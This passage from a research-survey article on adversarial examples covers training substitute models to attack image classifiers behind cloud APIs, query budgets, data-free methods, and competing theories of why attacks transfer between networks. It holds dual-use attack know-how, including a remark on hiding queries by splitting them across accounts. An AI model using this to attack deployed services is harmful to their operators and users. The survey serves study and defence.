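| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
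|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with alternating steps and sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These were simple digit classifiers with about 92% accuracy, not the companies' own image-recognition products. According to Amazon's documentation, its service trained a multinomial logistic regression. FGSM fools this kind of model on almost every digit when the attacker has the weights. The Amazon result therefore shows that an attacker can use 800 labels in place of the weights when the target is linear, but it provides little evidence about deep networks. Google did not disclose its method, but Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, suspected that it was also a shallow one.

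### Counting the queries

The labelled set doubles in every round, and the attacker needs to query each image only once, so starting with n seeds takes n × 2^ρ queries in total after ρ rounds. For 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. An attacker who pays per query or wants to avoid attention can't continue like this for long.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* introduced a cheaper version based on reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items from a list so that each is equally likely to be picked. The set doubles for the first σ rounds, and after that each round adds only κ new images, made from randomly chosen old ones. The total becomes

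n × 2^σ + κ × (ρ − σ)

An attacker who starts with 100 seed images and doubles the set in each of three rounds makes 800 queries. Adding 400 new images in each of the next seven rounds takes 2,800 more, for a total of 3,600. Doubling in all ten rounds would take 102,400.

Reservoir sampling saves queries but makes the substitute a somewhat worse copy. When the target was a deep network, a substitute network trained by the basic method matched its labels on 78.01% of the test digits. Alternating the sign of λ raised this to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%, which was still better than the basic method and took a small fraction of the queries. With both changes, the substitute matched logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers about as well. It matched a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, on only 48.62%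 of the digits.

Moshruba and Parsa used the full 102,400 queries, starting from 100 seeds, against small convolutional networks. On MNIST, most of the benefit came early. The substitute agreed with the target on about 72% of test images after the seeds alone, 90% after 800 queries and 96% at the end. The method did much worse on harder images, with 78% agreement on Fashion-MNIST and only 24% on CIFAR-10, where the target itself was 80% accurate. A hundred seeds were evidently too few for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. Agreement on CIFAR-10 was higher (31%) when the queries were seed images with their colours shifted, which requires no gradients.

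A target whose answers vary randomly also takes more queries to attack. Moshruba and Parsa attacked spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Their networks turned each pixel into a random series of pulses, so the same image could get different labels on different tries. On MNIST, attacks from the substitute changed the spiking network's answer for 24.5% of images, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary network. When the attacker asked about each image five times and kept the most common label, the rate for the spiking network rose to 63.6%, but the same number of queries then covered only a fifth as many images.

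### What affected the transfer rate

Papernot and colleagues tested nine substitute architectures against their own digit classifier, with an epsilon of 0.4. Transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, so their conclusion that the choice of architecture had little effect is only partly true. The substitute with the same architecture as the target had the highest rate. The three without convolutional layers had the lowest, all under 55%. The other five were between 61% and 66%, so the number and size of layers mattered little as long as at least one was convolutional. Replacing rectified linear units with smoother ones also made no significant difference.

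They also reported no strong link between a substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate. In the traffic-sign test, the substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as the two with 71.42%. Across the nine substitutes trained on digits, accuracy and transfer rate do have a correlation of 0.88, but this is largely because the networks without convolutional layers were worse on both measures. Among the five middling substitutes, there is no visible link. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the substitute's accuracy kept rising during training, but its transfer rate peaked within the first five passes through the data and then fell.

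The step size λ had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the substitute's accuracy by no more than three percentage points but cut the transfer rate at an epsilon of 0.25 from 22.35% to 10.82%. Training for more rounds after accuracy had levelled off raised the transfer rate by three to nine points at an epsilon of 0.3 or less and had no effect at larger values.

The size of the perturbation mattered more than any of these choices. With λ at 0.1, the transfer rate rose from 22.35% at an epsilon of 0.25 to 85.22% at 0.5. But a change of 0.5 can turn both black and white pixels the same grey, so the higher figure is not good evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

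### Other ways to get a substitute

An attacker who already has a suitable model, as in the attacks *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies, doesn't need to query the target. The model might be a public one trained for the same classes, or one the attacker has trained on their own data.

In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked a digit classifier from a tutorial for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They trained a network on MNIST without querying the classifier, and FGSM examples from that network fooled the classifier 77.96% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with much smaller perturbations, the rate was 39.10% for a network trained on the same images as the target. Training one's own model is therefore a strong alternative for attackers who have the right data, and querying is mainly useful to those who don't.

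An attacker with many images but no labels can use the target to label them. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) compared 44 earlier papers on training substitutes and ran their own tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table shows how often a ResNet-18 substitute gave the same label as a ResNet-34 target with 93.61% accuracy. CINIC-10 is a related collection with the same ten classes, and the generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model.

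| Queries | Target's own training images | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

Much of this efficiency probably comes from using a public ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. A smaller network trained from scratch reached only 51.0% with 1,000 of the target's own training images. Adding adversarially perturbed images to the queries, an idea close to that of Papernot and colleagues, made little difference. With 10,000 generated images, it changed agreement by −3.8 to +2.8 points, depending on the target. Selecting the most informative images to send raised agreement by three to five points, to 78.6% for the target in the table.

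High agreement doesn't guarantee high transfer. When Oliynyk and colleagues tested transfer with DeepFool, an attack that makes very small perturbations, only 0% to 16% of the examples transferred. They suspected that the perturbations were too small, which fits the 2013 finding that enlarged perturbations transfer much better. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) report in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* that many substitutes can match a target equally well and still differ in other respects. They measured fairness rather than transfer, but equally faithful substitutes could plausibly differ in their weaknesses too.

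### Training without real images

Zhou and colleagues developed DaST for an attacker who has no images. A generator network produces images from random numbers, the target labels them, and the substitute learns to give the same labels. Meanwhile, the generator learns to produce images that the two models label differently. The generator has a separate branch for each class, and a term in its loss rewards images that the substitute assigns to the intended class. Without this, the generated images might cover only a few classes.

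Using only the target's labels, DaST trained a substitute whose FGSM examples fooled the Azure classifier 98.21% of the time, but this took 20 million queries. The classifier was also weak, with 91.93% accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, examples from the label-only substitute succeeded 22.65% of the time, compared with 39.10% for examples from a network trained on real data. When DaST used the target's probabilities, success depended heavily on the substitute's architecture. Examples made with a many-step version of FGSM fooled a VGG-16 target 93.13% of the time when the substitute was a closely related VGG-13, but only 31.70% of the time when it was a ResNet-18.

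Most of the data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed also needed between one and thirty million queries. Image generators have sharply reduced that number. Shi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, trained a substitute on 200,000 of the resulting images and then refined it with labels from the target. They compared several methods on CIFAR-10, allowing each 150,000 label-only queries and an epsilon of 8/255. Untargeted FGSM examples fooled the target 7.48% of the time when the substitute was trained with Papernot and colleagues' method, 8.62% with DaST and 63.54% with Shi and colleagues' method.

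The comparison puts DaST at a disadvantage because it normally uses far more queries. "Data-free" also means something different here, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of real photographs and the attacker must know the class names. The substitute was already 80.6% accurate before its first query and 81.5% accurate after 5,000. The method is therefore closer to training on one's own data than to copying the target, and it should work less well for classes that an image generator can't produce.

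### When a direct attack is better

An attacker who can query the target can also skip the substitute and search for each adversarial example directly on the target. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on the Azure classifier, a direct attack that used only labels succeeded on every image tested. It needed about 671 queries per image, and its perturbations were about as large as DaST's.

An attacker needs queries only to train the substitute, and can then use it to make any number of examples. DaST used 20 million queries, enough to attack about 30,000 images directly at 671 queries each. The substitute for Amazon's similar digit classifier took only 2,000, which would cover direct attacks on about three images. An attacker with many images to alter would use far fewer queries by training a substitute like this one than by attacking each image directly.

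A direct attack makes more sense when the attacker has only a few images and each one must work, because the attacker can check each one against the target's answers. It is also better when the target is hard to copy or the attacker wants a particular wrong class. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, FGSM examples made with the best substitute produced the chosen class only 15.78% of the time.

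Direct attacks require access to the target while the attacker makes the examples, and they send it hundreds of slightly different versions of the same picture. Zhou and colleagues argued that queries for training a substitute are harder to trace because each image is different. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could also split the queries among several accounts. Either method might hide a few thousand queries, but hiding 20 million would be difficult.

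The number of queries that direct attacks need is still falling. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents a targeted attack that uses only labels and needs over 70% fewer queries than its predecessors. It starts from an image of the desired class and alters it to look like the original picture while keeping the starting image's main edges. The paper also suggests training a substitute on the answers that a direct attack has already collected, and using that substitute to guide the rest of the search.

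## Why does an example made on one network fool another?

An attacker with a substitute computes an FGSM step from one classifier's gradient and applies it to a classifier with a different one. For linear classifiers, simple arithmetic shows how much of the effect survives. Suppose the substitute has weights v, the target has weights w, and the image belongs to class +1. FGSM on the substitute moves each pixel by epsilon, against the sign of vᵢ. Where wᵢ has the same sign as vᵢ, the move lowers the target's score by epsilon·|wᵢ|. Where the signs differ, it raises the score by the same amount. Overall, the target's score falls by

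epsilon × (sum of |wᵢ| where the signs agree − sum of |wᵢ| where they disagree)

The sizes of the substitute's weights don't appear in this formula. Only their signs need to match those of the target's weights, especially for the pixels that most affect the target's output.

In the earlier three-pixel example, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.2 used a classifier's weights (2, −3, 1) to change the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The table shows the results of sending the same altered image to two other linear classifiers. The last column gives the score after an attack computed from the target's own weights.

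| Target's weights | Score before | Weights that agree | Weights that disagree | Score after transfer | Score after white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −2, −0.5) | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The altered image fools the first target but not the second. Even a white-box attack at this budget would not have fooled the second target, because its score starts high and its weights are small. The step computed on the substitute also transfers poorly to the second target, achieving a fifth of the white-box effect (0.1 out of 0.5), compared with three quarters on the first (0.6 out of 0.8).

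With many pixels, a slight majority of matching signs is enough to shift the score much more than random noise does. In the earlier case of 784 weights of size 0.05 and an epsilon of 0.25, full agreement shifts the score by 9.8. If only 60% of the signs agree, the shift is 1.96, still more than five times the typical effect of random noise. For a photograph with 150,528 equally important values, 51% agreement shifts the score nearly eight times as much as noise typically does.

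In a deep network, the target's gradient at the image replaces w, and the formula becomes an approximation that holds for small steps. Goodfellow and colleagues stated loosely that the perturbation needs a positive dot product with the gradient of the target's loss and that epsilon has to be large enough. This condition doesn't explain why two separately trained networks would agree more often than chance.

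### Similar weights, and the same wrong answer

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so attacks on it are also nearly the same.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tries to explain why classifiers that mislabel the same adversarial example often choose the same wrong class. This agreement is harder to explain than the errors alone. An image of a digit has nine wrong labels, and the target network makes an error if any of their scores exceeds the right label's. A perturbation that merely weakens the evidence for the right class may cause that. For two networks to agree on a wrong class, the perturbation has to give that class the highest score in both. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*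 compares networks to hastily written programs. Two such programs will both have bugs, but there is little reason to expect the same bug in each.

To test their hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow classifiers, a linear softmax model and a strongly non-linear RBF network.

| Share given the maxout network's wrong class | Softmax | RBF |
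|---|---|---|
| Of all examples that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Of examples that both models mislabelled | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second shows that the softmax model mislabelled about 65% of the examples that fooled the maxout network, while the RBF network mislabelled about 29% of them. The linear softmax model shares more of the maxout network's errors and agrees with it more often on the class, as the hypothesis predicts.

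The RBF network's 54.3% is surprisingly high, since a random choice among nine wrong classes would match only 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the RBF network also matched the softmax model's class 53.6% of the time, and inferred that it too behaves partly like a linear model. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any competent classifier will tend to mistake a 4 for a 9 rather than for a 0. Networks also tend to give some labels more often than others to strange inputs. Of the pure noise images that a maxout network confidently classified as digits, it labelled 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline, and some of the agreement probably doesn't come from similar weights.

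Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that carry over. It is also less convincing for photographs, because a linear classifier on raw pixels labels them badly. Deep networks that classify photographs well must have learned something the linear classifier lacks, and their similarity to that classifier can't explain why they share weaknesses in that part of what they learned.

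### Do the gradients align?

The team that attacked MetaMind's classifier directly measured sign agreement between networks. For MNIST test images, they recorded the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel in the substitute and in a target they had trained themselves. They then used a chi-square test to measure how far the two sets of signs departed from independence. Pairs of random sign patterns scored 596, while the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813 against the target. Signs agreed most often in the middle of the image, where the strokes are, and agreement there increased as the substitute learned from more labels.

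This shows that the signs are correlated, but the size of the statistic predicts transfer poorly. With 10,000 images, even a modest correlation produces a very large score. The substitute with the target's own architecture had the lowest score of the substitutes and the highest transfer rate.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a more useful measure. If an attacker with an L2 budget follows the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

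epsilon × ‖g‖₂ × cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would achieve epsilon × ‖g‖₂, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. The sign-agreement formula is the equivalent for the max norm.

The two measures can conflict, so a substitute that is good for one norm may not be good for another. In the three-pixel example, the substitute's weights have a cosine of 0.89 with the first target's weights and −0.18 with the second's. An L2 attacker using this substitute would therefore slightly raise the second target's score, whereas FGSM slightly lowers it.

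The formula separates the target's sensitivity, ‖g‖₂, from its alignment with the substitute. Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, how much the substitute's loss at a given point varies with the sample of data used to train it. If the loss varies a lot, an attack that climbs it can end at a peak that exists only in that substitute.

The researchers tested this on MNIST 8s and 9s. The target and the substitute each had 5,900 training images, with none in common, and the attacker made no queries to the target. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier, each with strong and with weak regularisation. Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool, but strongly regularised substitutes were more useful to the attacker, because their losses were more stable and their gradients matched those of the targets better on average. This remained true when the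 substitutes had only a fifth of the training images.

Across pairs of models, the average cosine predicted how similar the transferred perturbation was to the white-box one and how much of the white-box error it reproduced. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, which the attacker tried to evade by adding up to 30 features to an app.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, don't fit the formula. They have no gradient for an attacker to follow or match, but small perturbations made on most other models still fooled them on digits. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The digit examples transferred because the trees were sensitive to tiny changes in many pixels, a weakness that gradient alignment doesn't describe. Random forests held up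 much better on malware, where the attack changed only a few features.

Gradient alignment helps predict when an attack should transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients. Similar weights are one possible reason, and the other accounts below offer more.

### How many directions two models share

FGSM moves each image in a single direction. If no other direction fooled the substitute, a small difference between the models might stop the attack from transferring. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many such directions there are by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the loss enough to cause an error.

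In a linear approximation, if each perturbation must achieve at least a fraction α of the effect of a full gradient step, then at most 1/α² of them, rounded down, can be at right angles to one another. If 20% of the full effect is enough, the limit is 25. A smaller fraction is enough to fool a sensitive model, so an attacker can fool it in more directions, and these are more likely to overlap with another model's.

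The researchers tried this on two pairs of MNIST networks, with an L2 budget of 5. They also tested random mixtures of the directions they had found, to see whether the space between them was adversarial too. The counts are averages per image.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the substitute | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
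| Random mixtures that fool the substitute | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The well-known figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair. The convolutional pair, which is closer to the networks people use for images, shared only about two. The perturbation budget is also large, given that the closest images of a 4 and a 9 in Goodfellow's comparison were 2.83 apart. Even so, the random mixtures show that adversarial examples fill a continuous region around an image, and part of that region fools both models.

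Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must move in a given direction before each model changes its answer. For an ordinary deep network, the distance to this boundary in the adversarial direction averaged 1.64, and a second ordinary network's boundary was on average only 0.32 nearer or farther along the same line. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues found that enlarging a perturbation made it transfer much better. A perturbation that barely crosses the substitute's boundary may not reach the target's, but one that is 20% longer will often cross both.

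For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of the nearest image from another class, but the gaps were much larger for attacks made on a support vector machine. The general closeness suggests that models that learn the same task may divide the input space in nearly the same way, including where they are both wrong, so transfer doesn't require a special shared flaw.

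An attack that used no substitute model gives this some support. To fool classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s, the researchers computed the average 3 and the average 7. They then moved every image an L2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's, which left the digits easy to read.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
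| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The perturbation depends only on the data, yet it considerably lowers the accuracy of all four models. A proof shows that under certain conditions such a shift must fool a classifier on some images, and that accurate linear and quadratic classifiers for this task meet those conditions. The convolutional network does not meet them and was the hardest to fool.

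Tramèr and colleagues then constructed a case in which transfer fails. They started with a linear and a quadratic model that distinguished 3s from 7s, between which more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred. They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel indicates the digit on its own, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product.

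Both models remained easy to fool after retraining on these images. A single step along the gradient, the L2 counterpart of FGSM, fooled the linear model, and flipping the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. So two accurate, vulnerable models can have separate weaknesses if they rely on different features of the same images. The clue was artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real image dataset has the same property.

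### Predictive features that people can't see

The planted clue has two properties that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, believe are common in natural images: it predicts the class very well, and a small change reverses it. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

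average of y · f(x) > 0

and it is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

average of [min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. An example would be a faint texture found in most photographs of frogs. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network will use the texture as readily as the frog's legs. An attacker can then reverse the texture without anyone noticing.

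On this account, adversarial examples transfer because the fragile features belong to the data. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that alters those features affects all of the networks. This account also most directly explains why networks agree on the wrong class. If the perturbation adds real, though invisible, evidence for "dog", other networks should classify the image as "dog" too.

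To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted a new class, then labelled the image with that class. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels. They chose the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every cat a "dog".

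| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The fixed-rule version is more striking, because a network that learned what people see in the pictures would label cats as dogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% score must therefore come from something in the perturbations.

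To connect this to transfer, the researchers trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture scored on normal test images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. This fits the idea that both results depend on how many fragile features an architecture shares with ResNet-50. But with only five architectures, some other similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both.

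Three replies published together in August 2019 challenged parts of the argument:

- Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features. In the random version, these could account for at least 23.5 points out of an accuracy of 88%. They are a less likely explanation for the fixed-rule version, where the robust features point to the wrong class.
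- Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on images that were all mislabelled but not perturbed, and it still classified normal test images correctly at a useful rate. A network's errors can therefore teach another network even without hidden features in a perturbation. This weakens the inference from the relabelling experiment.
- Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier and not properties of the data.

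Nakkiran's examples limit the theory, but they are also some of the best evidence for its explanation of transfer. According to Ilyas and colleagues, these perturbations don't transfer, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify normal images. Both results are expected if transfer and this kind of learning depend on features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that fragile features cause every adversarial example, and in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) they said the replies had helped them refine their understanding.

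*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still draws this distinction, separating examples that use fragile features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. It is unclear how many examples belong to each group, and the answer probably depends on the attack.

One earlier result suggests that networks share these features only partly. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shi and colleagues, FGSM examples from the best substitute fooled the target about four times as often as they made it predict a chosen class. Some of the gap arises because FGSM is a crude way to target a class. But if the substitute and the target relied on the same evidence for each class, more of the examples should have produced the chosen class.

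### Too many features for the available dimensions

A network may also be fragile because of how it stores features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, for instance, reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of 512 numbers. Each feature is a direction in the layer, and at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

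Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, then reading feature j from the layer gives

aⱼ + sum over the other features of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

In a normal image, most strengths are zero and the second term stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly at once so that all the interference pushes towards the wrong class. To turn class j into class k, the best perturbation changes the input for each class in proportion to how far that class's direction points from j towards k, so it also alters evidence for classes that seem unrelated to the attack.

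The researchers tested this on an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the largest total. This let them check that a perturbation had not changed the right answer. The networks had to represent 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 30 in 10, or 90 in 30. The attacks that PGD found nearly matched the predicted ones, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

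They then varied which kinds of evidence tend to occur together in the data, and compared networks trained from different random starting points.

| Evidence for different classes | Arrangement of features across networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Highly variable | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Correlated across all classes | Nearly identical | 98% |

A network keeps interference low between features that often occur together, so correlations in the data limit how it can pack its features. When the correlations are strong, there is essentially one good arrangement, up to rotation, and every network learns it. Rotation doesn't affect the attack, because the best perturbation depends only on the angles between features.

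*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers networks that compute the same function but have different internal representations, for example because one is a rotation of the other. Any attack on the input that fools one network also fools the other. A perturbation added directly to one network's internal representation usually fails on the other, because the same numbers represent something different there. For an input attack to transfer, the networks need to behave alike near the image, but their internal representations can differ.

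The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the interference pattern in that layer predicted how an attack affected the scores of uninvolved classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. Networks with the 2-dimensional layer were only 58.7% accurate. Interference patterns were similar across training runs, as transfer requires, but the main image experiments did not measure transfer rates. The researchers describe superposition as sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not necessary.

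This account fits well with the linear one, because linearity lets small changes add up and the arrangement of features determines which changes matter. It conflicts with Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute a feature's fragility to how it appears in the data. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. The artificial task gives their view some support, since all of its evidence was genuine and attacks appeared only when the network had to compress it. The relabelling experiment doesn't settle the matter, because an attack based on interference also adds some real evidence for the wrong class, and a new network could learn from that.

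### Leaving the surface of natural images

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Mathematicians often model this part as a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Chen and Liu explain transfer by how classifiers behave just off this surface.

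They assume that a classifier for two classes is a product of two functions. The first is positive for points closer to one class and negative for points closer to the other. The second measures closeness to the surface:

φ(x) = (r − d) / (r + d)

where d is the distance from x to the surface and r is a constant. On the surface, φ is 1. At a distance of r it is 0, and at 2r it is −1/3. When φ becomes negative it reverses the sign of the product, so the classifier changes its answer even though x is still much closer to its original class.

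If the substitute and the target have the same φ, they change their answers at the same distance from the surface. Chen and Liu prove that in this case every adversarial example made on the substitute transfers, as long as the image is in the region the substitute has learned to classify. This holds even if the substitute has learned the wrong class for the image, because reversing φ changes both models' answers. Chen and Liu use this result to explain why examples made on inaccurate substitutes can transfer well.

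They also suggest why transfer attacks often fail. Where the surface curves sharply, a short step away from one part of it may lead back towards another, so the attacker never gets far enough from the surface to cause an error. They prove that off-surface adversarial examples exist for every image if r is smaller than a constant that depends on the curvature.

The theory assumes that the two models share the function that causes the errors, so it's no surprise that they make the same errors. It doesn't show that real networks share such a function. The result is also weaker for networks of rectified linear units that approximate these classifiers. For those, Chen and Liu prove only that the target won't remain confident in its original answer when given an adversarial example from the substitute, not that its answer will change.

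The theory has particular trouble explaining why networks agree on the same wrong class. Its detailed results cover only two classes, where there is just one wrong answer, so they don't address the question. In the version for more classes, all the scores are multiplied by the same factor φ, so a positive φ leaves the top class unchanged and a negative φ moves the lowest-scoring class to the top. Real networks more often confuse classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog.

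Chen and Liu argue that similar boundaries don't explain transfer, because inaccurate substitutes also produce transferable examples. But a substitute can mislabel many images and still have a boundary close to the target's around the images that the attacker wants to alter, so similar boundaries could still explain the transfer. Their view that attacks leave the surface is also compatible with superposition, since Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks to combine features in ways that natural images don't.

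### Different causes for different pairs

Recent comparisons of many models suggest that no single explanation covers every pair. In the benchmark in *Defense That Attacks*, perturbations transferred well between small and large versions of the same design with ordinary training, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 or from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. The paper attributes this to the similar features that such pairs learn. Perturbations from ordinarily trained substitutes transferred less well between unrelated designs. Maps of which pixels influenced a DenseNet121 showed that it relied on small, localised details, which may be peculiar to one kind of network.

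*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that the cause of transfer can depend on the attack as well as on the pair of networks. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether two detectors shared a backbone, the main body of the network, and for another, more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. The first result fits explanations based on how a network represents images, and the second fits those based on features of the data. The study didn't measure gradients or representations, so these links are plausible but untested. It also found that a low transfer rate may only mean that the substitute is a poor match for the target, and a different substitute could still succeed.

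## Which attacks transfer best, and why can one step beat many?

Taking more gradient steps makes an attack stronger on the substitute but can make it weaker on the target. Wang and colleagues showed this in their February 2026 benchmark, for which they reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255. Iterative untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255 each. In most tests the substitute was ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

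The undefended targets were three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The table shows how often each network was wrong.

| Network | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Iterative FGSM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the substitute) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
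| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| PiT (transformer) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| Swin (transformer) | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% |

Iterative FGSM fooled the substitute twice as often as FGSM but was less successful than FGSM on all seven other networks. Both attacks did poorly on the transformers. The benchmark counts any wrong answer as a success, so the 7.5% success rate on ViT may include mistakes it would have made without an attack.

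### Why extra steps can hurt

Iterative FGSM divides the budget into T steps of size α = epsilon/T and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y)))

The clip keeps every pixel within epsilon of its original value. Because the attack adjusts its direction at each step, it can follow curves in the substitute's loss that a single long step ignores. But many of those curves exist only in the substitute. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (Mi, 2026) describes the result as overfitting. The perturbation fits one network too closely and does badly on others, just as an overfitted model memorises its training data and does badly on new data.

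Iterating can also produce a smaller perturbation. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16/255. In iterative FGSM, if a pixel's slope is positive in seven of the ten steps and negative in three, the pixel ends up only four steps, or 6.4/255, from where it started. Since larger perturbations transfer better, part of FGSM's advantage may come from its larger perturbation.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) tested four ImageNet networks against one another on images that all four classified correctly. FGSM transferred better than its iterative version for ten of the twelve source-target pairs. For the other two, both with Inception v3 as the target, the iterative version did better by three to five percentage points.

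Which attack transfers better also depends on how transfer is measured. Kurakin and colleagues attacked one Inception v3 network and tested the examples on another that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. Among examples that fooled the first network, 56% of those made with FGSM also fooled the second, compared with 46% of those made with the iterative attack. But when they counted every altered image, the second network's error rates were almost equal, at 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack. The iterative attack had fooled the first network more often, so its lower transfer rate applied to more examples. The first measure is relevant to an attacker who tests examples on the substitute and discards the failures, while the second is relevant to one who sends everything. The 2026 benchmark uses the second measure.

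### Momentum

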